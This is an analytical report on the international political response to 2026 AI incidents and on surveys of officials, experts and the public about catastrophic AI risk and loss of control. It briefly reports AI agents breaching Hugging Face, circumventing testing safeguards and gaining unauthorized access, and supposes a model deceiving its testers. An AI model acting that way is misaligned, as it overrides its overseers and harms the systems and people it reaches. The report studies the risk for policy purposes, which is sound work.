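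The AI incidents of 2026 did not quickly bring governments closer together. On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible for the breach Hugging Face had reported five days earlier. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists what had followed by early September: questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures from two other labs, and Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. It lists no joint action by governments.

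September, by contrast, brought a new wave of alarm, which Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces mainly to Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing down. Two days later, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to countries and AI developers about "unprecedented risks", as CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports.

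In an interview in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), published on 16 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he had been calling colleagues abroad to discuss a political response to warnings from the leaders of the three largest American AI companies about developments in their own firms. He found the warnings very thought-provoking and said that governments would have intervened if the heads of three arms manufacturers had announced that they were losing control of their products. He did not mention the Hugging Face breach.

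So the breach alone produced no joint response in two months, while the insiders' warnings helped produce one in less than two weeks. But the breach may have influenced Oslo indirectly through Amodei, who had studied it and given it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, so the timing is not clear support for the view that no incident is necessary. Few prime ministers can judge from a technical report whether an AI agent's actions were alarming or merely embarrassing. They rely on people who can, and in July those people had not yet raised the alarm so publicly.

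The timing of this diplomacy is also hard to interpret, because world leaders gather in New York for the UN General Assembly every September. Some of it would have waited until then whatever the executives did.

### The UN panel's brief

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the breach on 21 September, as the leaders were arriving. Its members do not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. But according to the panel's press release, they also refuse to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems "will stay controllable".

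That is scientifically defensible, since a handful of incidents with one generation of agents can't support a forecast about much stronger ones. It also guards against the common mistake of hearing "we cannot say how likely it is" as "it is unlikely". But it doesn't help a finance minister who must choose between AI safety and flood defences. The brief could bring governments closer on whether a danger exists and which danger it is, but each was free to keep its existing view of how likely the danger is and how soon it may come.

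The panel made no recommendations, but it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. It also pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. That is a reason to share reports, whether people blame the agents or the companies.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the brief the same day. Its article *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) quotes the panel on careless security and on agents with goals of their own, and identifies both companies as American. Readers in Beijing could take it as a warning about AI or about the United States.

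### The Norwegian and Finnish appeal

Also on 21 September, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories write that capable AI systems have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They also cite the warnings of leading scientists and executives, and conclude that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control.

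They call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise. They also ask UN members to consider a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

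Some of the demands fit the incidents better than others. Testing before release would have done little to prevent the Hugging Face breach, though an independent evaluator might have noticed that the agents were poorly contained. Shared reporting fits the Medicare case much better, because Australia did not learn of the incident for months.

The first list has 22 names. Two are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, so they represent 20 countries by the count in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026): Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave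 the total as 21 and listed the most important absentees: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India.

The companies whose agents caused the incidents are all American, and none of the 20 governments has authority over them. Apart from the Netherlands, which has a place in the chip supply chain, these governments could offer little except their signatures and access to their own markets. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he welcomed the week's speeches but wanted every country to license AI systems, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. A country can shut companies out without anyone's permission, but the signatories did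 not threaten to do so.

### Britain and France at the Security Council

Two of the missing governments sounded at least as worried as those that had signed. At the Security Council on 23 September, where Amodei and Sam Altman testified, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the companies' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." Borenstein and Peltz report that he promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the dawn of the atomic age. He said the world must regulate AI as it had the atom. The United States told the meeting that such worries did not justify new global institutions.

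Miliband's government had not signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal two days earlier, although he plainly accepted its premise. Britain and France had their own plans, at the G20 and in Paris. A missing signature on one appeal is therefore weak evidence of how worried a government is, as earlier signatures were.

The Council's debate on AI a year earlier, on 24 September 2025, offers a rough comparison. According to the United Nations' summary, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, speakers already thought AI could pose an existential threat, but through "misuse or weaponization", especially by armed forces. Speakers in 2026 were no more alarmed, but some of their alarm was about a different danger. Miliband and Barrot were responding to a warning about AI that gets out of control by itself.

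Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told the General Assembly that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and that his country needed peace before then. For him, "human control" meant control over weapons that already target Ukrainian soldiers. He and Støre could have agreed with each other's speeches while worrying about different kinds of machines.

### The Paris declaration of November

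President Macron brought governments, researchers and companies together in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories, which has six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The list also has ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

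By the next day, Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The list of companies no longer included Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, which left nine. Neither version explains why. The text also changed slightly. In the Canadian version, the signatories want quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

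They promise to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, particularly for misuse and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also want governments and companies to promptly share information about serious "AI control incidents". Developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms that can shut their models down, "including during training and internal use". The Hugging Face breach happened at that stage, so this commitment addresses it more directly than a rule about testing before release would.

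*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA nevertheless thought the declaration was too weak. The wording supports this criticism. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with their existing arrangements. On sharing incidents across borders, the signatories see value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They mention no penalties. They do promise whistleblowers secure channels and protection from retaliation, a month after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over how they handled sensitive information.

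The United States, China and India had still not signed. Only five of the 20 countries in the September appeal had signed in Paris by 10 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Australia, Singapore, Spain and the European Commission had not. No Chinese developer had signed, and neither had Google, Meta or xAI. Meta's absence fits Mark Zuckerberg's view that safety is up to each company. Google's and xAI's absences are harder to explain, because Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had both publicly endorsed Amodei's essay in September.

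Three days after Paris, Britain and Norway issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance. Britain had not signed Norway's appeal in September, but by November the two governments were at least working together.

### Sharper about the mechanism, milder about the harm

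| | On loss of control | Worst harm named | Capability or risk thresholds | Likelihood or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Unintended issues of control" | "Catastrophic harm" | None | None |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | Models might "evade human oversight" | "Severe risks" | Promised | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | None | None | None |
| Norwegian and Finnish appeal, September 2026 | Systems have already got round safeguards | "Serious risks" | States should meet when AI crosses them | None |
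| Paris, November 2026 | "Loss of control" from autonomy or misalignment | "Large-scale damages" | None | None |

The biggest change is that governments moved from describing what a model might do, as ministers did at Seoul, to describing what models had done, as heads of government did in Paris in September 2026. A government that signed the Paris statement will find it harder to later dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. The signatories also used the researchers' own term, "loss of control", and named misalignment as a cause.

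But the incidents did not lead governments to use the word "catastrophic" again, though they had accepted it in 2023, before any AI agent had broken into anything. This may be because the incidents were small. Leaders who cite a real event as proof of a danger tend to describe a danger of about the same size. It is easier to argue from theory that AI could cause extinction than to argue it from a few stolen credentials. A series of minor incidents could therefore produce firm agreement on a danger much smaller than the one researchers fear.

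As the empty last column shows, neither text includes the insiders' estimates or Amodei's forecast about the internet, though the September appeal says that everyone must "act now".

### Did anyone change their mind?

Most of the 20 countries that signed the September appeal had already expressed concern about AI. Ten had endorsed the Bletchley or Seoul texts themselves, and four more had done so through the EU. The other six were Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway and South Africa. These six may have become concerned only later, but their absence from the summits doesn't show that, because Britain and South Korea invited only some countries.

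The same lists also support a less encouraging reading. At Seoul, 27 countries described AI that evades human oversight. Only 12 of them have signed either of the later texts: nine signed the September appeal at its launch, and Britain, France and Japan signed in Paris. The other 15 include the United States, India, Italy and South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit. So fewer than half of the governments that had described the danger as a possibility signed a text about it after it had begun to happen. Some may simply have been slow, since Støre and Stubb assembled their list within days and both texts remain open for signature. The US government had also changed hands since Seoul. Still, the Seoul countries should have been the easiest to bring together again if the incidents had been widely persuasive.

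France is the government most likely to have really changed its view. Macron hosted a summit in Paris in February 2025 whose text left out loss of control, and another there in November 2026 whose text included it. The earlier summits suggested that the wording follows the host's priorities, but a change of host can't explain this difference. The incidents and the executives' warnings are an obvious explanation.

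Another explanation is that Macron had a smaller group to please. Sixty signatories, including China and India, had to accept the 2025 text, while only nine governments had to accept the 2026 text. France had also endorsed the strong wording at Seoul, so at most it returned to a view it had already expressed. It probably did come to consider the danger more pressing, since it also convened the Security Council.

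Britain's record suggests that its position hardly changed. It refused to sign the February 2025 text because it considered it too vague and too weak on security. The text it signed in November 2026 dealt with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, which was roughly what it had been asking for. Australia's case is similar. Albanese signed the September appeal in the month his government learned of the Medicare breach, but Australia had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts before the breach.

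Of the two powers that matter most, the American government rejected global rules before and after the incidents, and China has called for human control of AI since 2023. Neither signed anything with the worried group. They did agree on their own channel for reporting incidents, which suggests that the summer's events gave them something practical to discuss, even if those events did not change what they believed.

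The milder form of the warning-shot hypothesis is therefore half right. As it predicts, the change was sudden. Between February and November, governments went from a text without the word "risk" to one that names misalignment, which is hard to explain as steady progress. But the change happened mostly among governments that were already inclined to worry, and the incidents gave them an occasion to express that worry and examples to cite. Those governments still benefited, because each now has public confirmation that the others regard loss of control as a present problem.

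### Would a worse incident do more?

No AI incident has yet killed people on the scale of Chernobyl, so the idea that such a disaster would bring governments together is untested. A disaster would get more attention than a breach at a software company, but it would not necessarily be easier to interpret. Investigators would again find an agent that did something nobody had asked for and a company that had failed to contain it, and this time the company would have lawyers and a great deal of money at stake in the findings.

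Governments might also disagree about whether an incident was an accident. Suppose an agent from a Chinese laboratory shut down hospitals in Texas. Chinese officials might sincerely report a loss of control, and American officials might take the report as a cover story for a deliberate attack. Chinese officials would face the same problem if an American agent shut down hospitals in a Chinese city. A channel for reporting incidents could help, but only if both governments had already learned to trust it on smaller matters.

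Even if everyone understood a disaster in the same way, they would draw a lesson specific to that disaster. After a deadly cyberattack by runaway agents, governments would probably agree to protect hospitals and power grids better, and might consider the problem solved. But researchers most fear agents that would cause no trouble until they were much harder to stop.

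## What do surveys of officials, experts and the public show?

Governments word their declarations with allies, rivals and companies in mind. People answering an anonymous survey have less reason to please anyone, and researchers can ask them how likely a catastrophe is and when it might come, which the declarations leave out. But surveys have their own problems, and the people whose views matter most answer the fewest surveys.

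### Officials and other leaders

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. In late 2019 and 2020, the researchers asked them open questions about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years and how well governments were handling those dangers. Many doubted that existing arrangements would cope, and several thought it would take a disaster to improve them.

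The interviews show how awkward the subject was, though sixteen people found largely through trusted contacts can't represent all policymakers. One interviewee thought talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and suggested calling it "tail end risk mitigation". Another, who had left the civil service, hoped that within three to five years people could mention such work to a four-star general without looking like a "doomsday prepper".

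The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). About 87% work or have worked for the US government, and 36% have experience at the State Department, so the sample probably includes some diplomats. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, co-wrote the report's foreword.

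When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33%. The median is a poor guide to individual views because the answers clustered at both extremes, and the middle half ranged from 15% to 75%. One in four put the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more. Among those who both estimated the risk of catastrophe and said how much they would accept, 61% put the actual risk at or above their own limit.

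These answers express far more worry than anything the Trump administration has said, but "outside human control" is as open to interpretation as "loss of control". Some respondents may have counted an incident like the Hugging Face breach, while others may have counted only a permanent loss of control. The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face reported the breach. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili says she is sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results.

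The sample also leans towards people who were already paying attention to AI. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the project. But the threat respondents named most often was misuse by adversaries, which 72% ranked among their top three. Only 39% ranked the gradual handover of decisions to AI systems that highly. These practitioners are therefore closer to official American policy on which dangers matter most than one would expect from their estimates.

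There is much less evidence about legislators. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov carried out, found that 44% of British MPs were optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the American congressional aides surveyed want a combination of federal and state rules. Neither result shows how likely the respondents think a catastrophe is.

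Other evidence comes from what legislators say or sign. *What Washington Says About AGI* identifies roughly 20 of the 535 members of Congress who take seriously the prospect of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental work). Some of the 20, such as the Republican representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, discuss only the danger of losing a race to China. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has briefed parliamentarians since September 2024 and asked them to support a statement on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, more than 100 had supported it by February 2026.

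The hundred signatories are a small minority of Parliament, whose two houses have well over 1,300 members, and the list doesn't show what the others think. Unlike an anonymous survey, a public list helps create common knowledge, which was ControlAI's stated aim.

At a Yale summit in June 2023, 42% of 119 chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five or ten years, and the other 58% said that could never happen or that they weren't worried. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 leaders and experts from business, government, universities and civil society to rate the severity of 33 global risks. Harmful outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, each up one place from the year before. These respondents saw AI as a serious problem for later, although the category covers everything from lost jobs to extinction.

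No survey of Chinese or Indian officials' estimates of catastrophic AI risk appears to be public, and nobody seems to have asked officials in several countries the same question about it. Surveys therefore can't show whether the US and Chinese governments agree on how likely a catastrophe is, so readers have to rely on speeches and readouts instead.

### Experts

The most quoted recent figures on expert opinion come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology consulted 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

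The researchers divided AI risk into 24 categories, and each expert rated only those they knew about. Experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk in the five years to 2030. If governments and organisations took no new precautions, experts gave a catastrophic outcome an average probability of at least 10% for 18 risks. The average was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21%). With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, it stayed above 10% for five risks.

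"Catastrophic" had a broad meaning here. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, or did comparable damage to democracy, privacy, the environment or the like. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five such years would pass the financial threshold even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. Many of the outcomes they counted would fall well short of mass death, lasting loss of control or extinction.

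The averages also conceal a lot of disagreement. An average of 21% could come from ten experts who all said 21%, or from eight who said 5% and two who said 85%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts' severity estimates differed most in the probability they gave to catastrophe, even after the experts had read one another's reasons.

The 18 figures also do not mean that disaster is nearly certain. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The researchers warn against combining the figures this way, because the experts did not estimate the combined probability and the catastrophes would probably be correlated.

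A narrower definition gives much lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, as well as members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey of May and June 2026, which asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly. When no scenario was specified, the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

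The institute contrasts those figures with a 25% chance of human extinction that it attributes to Dario Amodei, but his 25% also covered outcomes other than extinction. The institute's staff specialize in forecasting, so journalists and ministers could certainly make the same mistake.

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, dates from late 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but a minority with much higher estimates raised the mean to 14.4%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

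| Who answered | Event | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US security practitioners, 2026 | AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median 33% |
| AI risk specialists, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities alone | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting panel's experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | Median 0.3% |
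| Forecasting panel's experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median 5% |

Much of the variation in the table comes from differences in the events being forecast, but some comes from differences in who was asked. The forecasting panel's experts gave the smaller disaster a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it happened by 2050 at all. Together, these imply a probability of roughly 15% by 2031. The AI risk specialists gave 21.5% to a single category of risk by 2030, with the same financial threshold and a far higher threshold for deaths. Their definition also included damage to democracy and privacy, among other harms, which may explain part of the gap. The specialists were also rating the risks they work on, and people tend to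 choose such work because they are worried.

The lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI's progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly. Forecasting capabilities well doesn't prove good judgement about catastrophe, which nobody has had a chance to demonstrate. Still, anyone who underestimates how fast AI improves will probably underestimate how soon it becomes dangerous.

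Experts also disagree about whether people overstate catastrophic AI risks. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because an engineer can take a danger seriously and still think others exaggerate it. When rating their agreement with the second statement on a five-point scale, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers each averaged above 3.

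### The public

In a May 2026 survey of 1,330 adult US citizens, fewer than two in ten expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and more than twice as many expected a negative one (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Nearly two thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But many respondents were pessimistic about the economy, household utility bills and mental health, and people can worry about these without expecting AI to cause a catastrophe.

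Support for strict rules is just as hard to interpret. American voters prefer required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). In a YouGov poll of January 2025, 60% of British adults favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans (Perrigo, *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI*, 2025). Advocacy groups were behind both polls, and ControlAI commissioned the British one. Voters may also want a ban because they fear extinction or because they fear losing their jobs.

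People's general attitudes to AI are a poor guide to their beliefs about disaster. In the forecasting panel, the groups that thought a disaster more likely were also more optimistic about AI overall. In the June 2026 survey, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance to an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters may have given higher figures on both questions because they expected AI to have larger effects, both good and bad.

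Public attitudes to AI differ greatly between countries. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Half of Americans said it did, compared with about a fifth of Indians and 16% of South Koreans. A year earlier, Ipsos asked almost 24,000 people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 46% in Britain and 39% in the United States.

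Part of that difference comes from the samples. Ipsos polls online, and it warns that its respondents in countries such as China and India are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Such people gain most from new technology. Familiarity with AI also matters. Only 14% of Indians told Pew they had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes, and they see less criticism of it in their media.

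But some of the optimism is probably real. For many people in China and India, new technology has arrived with rising incomes, while Americans and Britons associate it more with social media and threatened office jobs. People who trust their government to control a technology also have less reason to fear it. In a Pew survey, 89% of Indians said they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. South Koreans are rich, well informed and free to complain, yet few are mainly concerned about AI, which suggests that poverty, lack of information and fear of speaking out don't fully explain the optimism elsewhere.

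The Pew and Ipsos polls don't show that Chinese or Indian people think a catastrophe is less likely, because neither poll included a question about one. Someone in Shanghai might love AI products and still think, as many Chinese scientists do, that a future system could escape human control. The polls do suggest that the Chinese and Indian governments face less public pressure to slow AI down than the American government does.

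### How the question changes the answer

Most people have little practice with very small probabilities, so the form of a question can affect their answers more than its subject does. For a 2023 report, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second, so neither deserves much trust as a measure of what people believe.

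The wording of a question can also affect AI researchers' estimates. Grace and colleagues asked a random subset of the researchers they surveyed how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. The first outcome cannot be more likely than the second, which includes it. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

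Question wording can cause errors even in a well-designed panel survey. Early on, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, then reported the answers as the probability that each description would prove correct. But someone who is nearly certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 30% of the other panellists to call it something else. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the problem in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

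Even answers to identically worded questions may not be comparable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in July 2023, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Students may be less worried than voters, or people may have been more willing to agree while the statement was in the news.

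People can also call a risk serious when a pollster names it but rarely think about it otherwise. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, but more were concerned about nuclear weapons, a world war, a pandemic and climate change. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name three possible causes of human extinction by 2100 without suggesting any, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI, according to Rethink Priorities. Politicians deciding what to prioritize will care more about these unprompted answers.

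Experts are no more united on priorities. When Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, only 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

Who responds to a survey can affect its results as much as the questions do. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried about catastrophe, and 25% of the worried ones and 10% of the others respond. The survey will have 75 worried respondents and 70 unworried ones, so it will report that 52% are worried when the true figure is 30%. The response rate in this invented example is 14.5%, about the same as the 15% that Grace and colleagues achieved. They paid respondents and kept the invitation vague to limit this bias, but can't have removed it entirely. Saeri and colleagues got responses from 20% of the people they invited, who knew the survey was about AI risk. Of the respondents who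 gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America and only 17 people were from Asia. Twelve of the experts worked for governments.

This problem is worse in surveys at specialist events. One reader of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who worry mainly about AI's present harms are unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security".

### Has the spread narrowed?

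Rising worry is easy to mistake for growing agreement. The estimates in this table are invented:

| | Five people's estimates of a catastrophe | Median | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% | 5% | 30 |
| Worry rises | 2%, 4%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 10% | 30 |
| Views converge | 8%, 9%, 10%, 11%, 12% | 10% | 1.5 |

The median has doubled in both of the later cases, but the five people have come to share a view only in the last. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask the same question repeatedly and publish the spread of answers, and very few have done both.

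Surveys show no clear sign that AI researchers are converging on how likely a catastrophe is. Grace and earlier collaborators asked them in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and the median answer was 5% each time. Like Amodei, researchers did come to expect powerful AI sooner. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. However, different researchers answered each time, and all three surveys came before the incidents of 2026.

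A panel that keeps the same members avoids that weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends the forecasting panel's approach because it may help separate real changes of mind from noise. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

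The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. The experts also came to agree more with each other, as the share who thought an 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. This is the best evidence of convergence in any of these surveys, but it concerns the size of AI's effects, and people who agree that AI will matter as much as electricity can still disagree about whether it will kill them.

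Much disagreement also remains among experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), differences between experts account for roughly half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. If experts converged, the differences between them would shrink towards zero, even if every expert remained unsure.

Public worry about AI has risen more clearly than public agreement about it. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. Ipsos found that the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by four points in the United States between 2022 and 2024 and by five in China, widening the gap between the two countries from 43 points to 44. France and Germany each gained ten points and moved closer to China, but because their publics became more hopeful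 about AI products.

No survey of officials has been repeated. The interviews of 2019 and 2020 and the American survey of 2026 asked different people different questions, so they can't show a trend in estimates. They do suggest that the subject became easier to raise, but the American practitioners disagreed widely. Half of them gave estimates outside the range of 15% to 75%. The odds at the top of that range (3 to 1) are about 17 times the odds at the bottom (about 1 to 6).

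## Do people who disagree about AI risk converge when they share evidence?

Two officials who give very different odds of losing control of AI may have read different things. If so, their disagreement should be easy to reduce by giving them the same evidence and time to discuss it. Mathematicians and economists have worked out when this should make people's estimates converge, and the Forecasting Research Institute has twice tried it with people who disagree about AI risk.

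### When beliefs should meet

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same priors (the probabilities they held before seeing the evidence) cannot knowingly end up with different estimates. "Rational" here means that they use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on new evidence. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the result also requires that their current estimates and their rationality be common knowledge between them. They don't have to show each other their evidence, because each person's estimate reveals something about the evidence behind it.

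Suppose two inspectors both start by giving an AI catastrophe a 5% chance. One reads a confidential report about a model that deceived its testers and moves to 20%, while the other reads a reassuring audit and moves to 1%. When they exchange figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. If the two documents are independent, both inspectors arrive at about 4.6%.

Real disputes rarely meet these conditions. If the inspectors had started at 20% and 1% without any private evidence, they would have learned from the exchange only that their priors differed. A minister who wants to protect an industry or win a budget may also state an estimate they don't believe.

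*Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (Blackwell and Dubins, 1962) shows that two people don't need to start with the same beliefs to converge. If neither rules out anything the other considers possible, and both watch the same events forever, their forecasts of what comes next will almost certainly grow closer together. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million can therefore come to agree with someone who puts it much higher, but no evidence will move someone who puts it at exactly zero. The theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes, though, and people who want to prevent a catastrophe have to agree before it happens.

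People can also keep disagreeing however much evidence they share. The usual results on agreement assume that people know how often each kind of evidence would appear if a claim were true and if it were false. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that vanishingly small doubts about these frequencies can leave people with substantially different beliefs even after an infinite amount of evidence.

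Two analysts can see the same evidence and never converge, as a simplified case shows. One starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that AI is heading for catastrophe, and the other thinks the chance is 1%. They follow a long series of safety tests. Both expect AI models to fail 80% of the tests if AI is heading for catastrophe and 20% if it is not. Both also allow a 1% chance that the tests are badly designed and could produce any failure rate in either case. The failure rate settles at 60%. Since this fits neither prediction, both analysts conclude that the tests are badly designed and reveal nothing about catastrophe. Their estimates therefore stay at 20% and 1%, and more tests of the same kind will not bring them closer.

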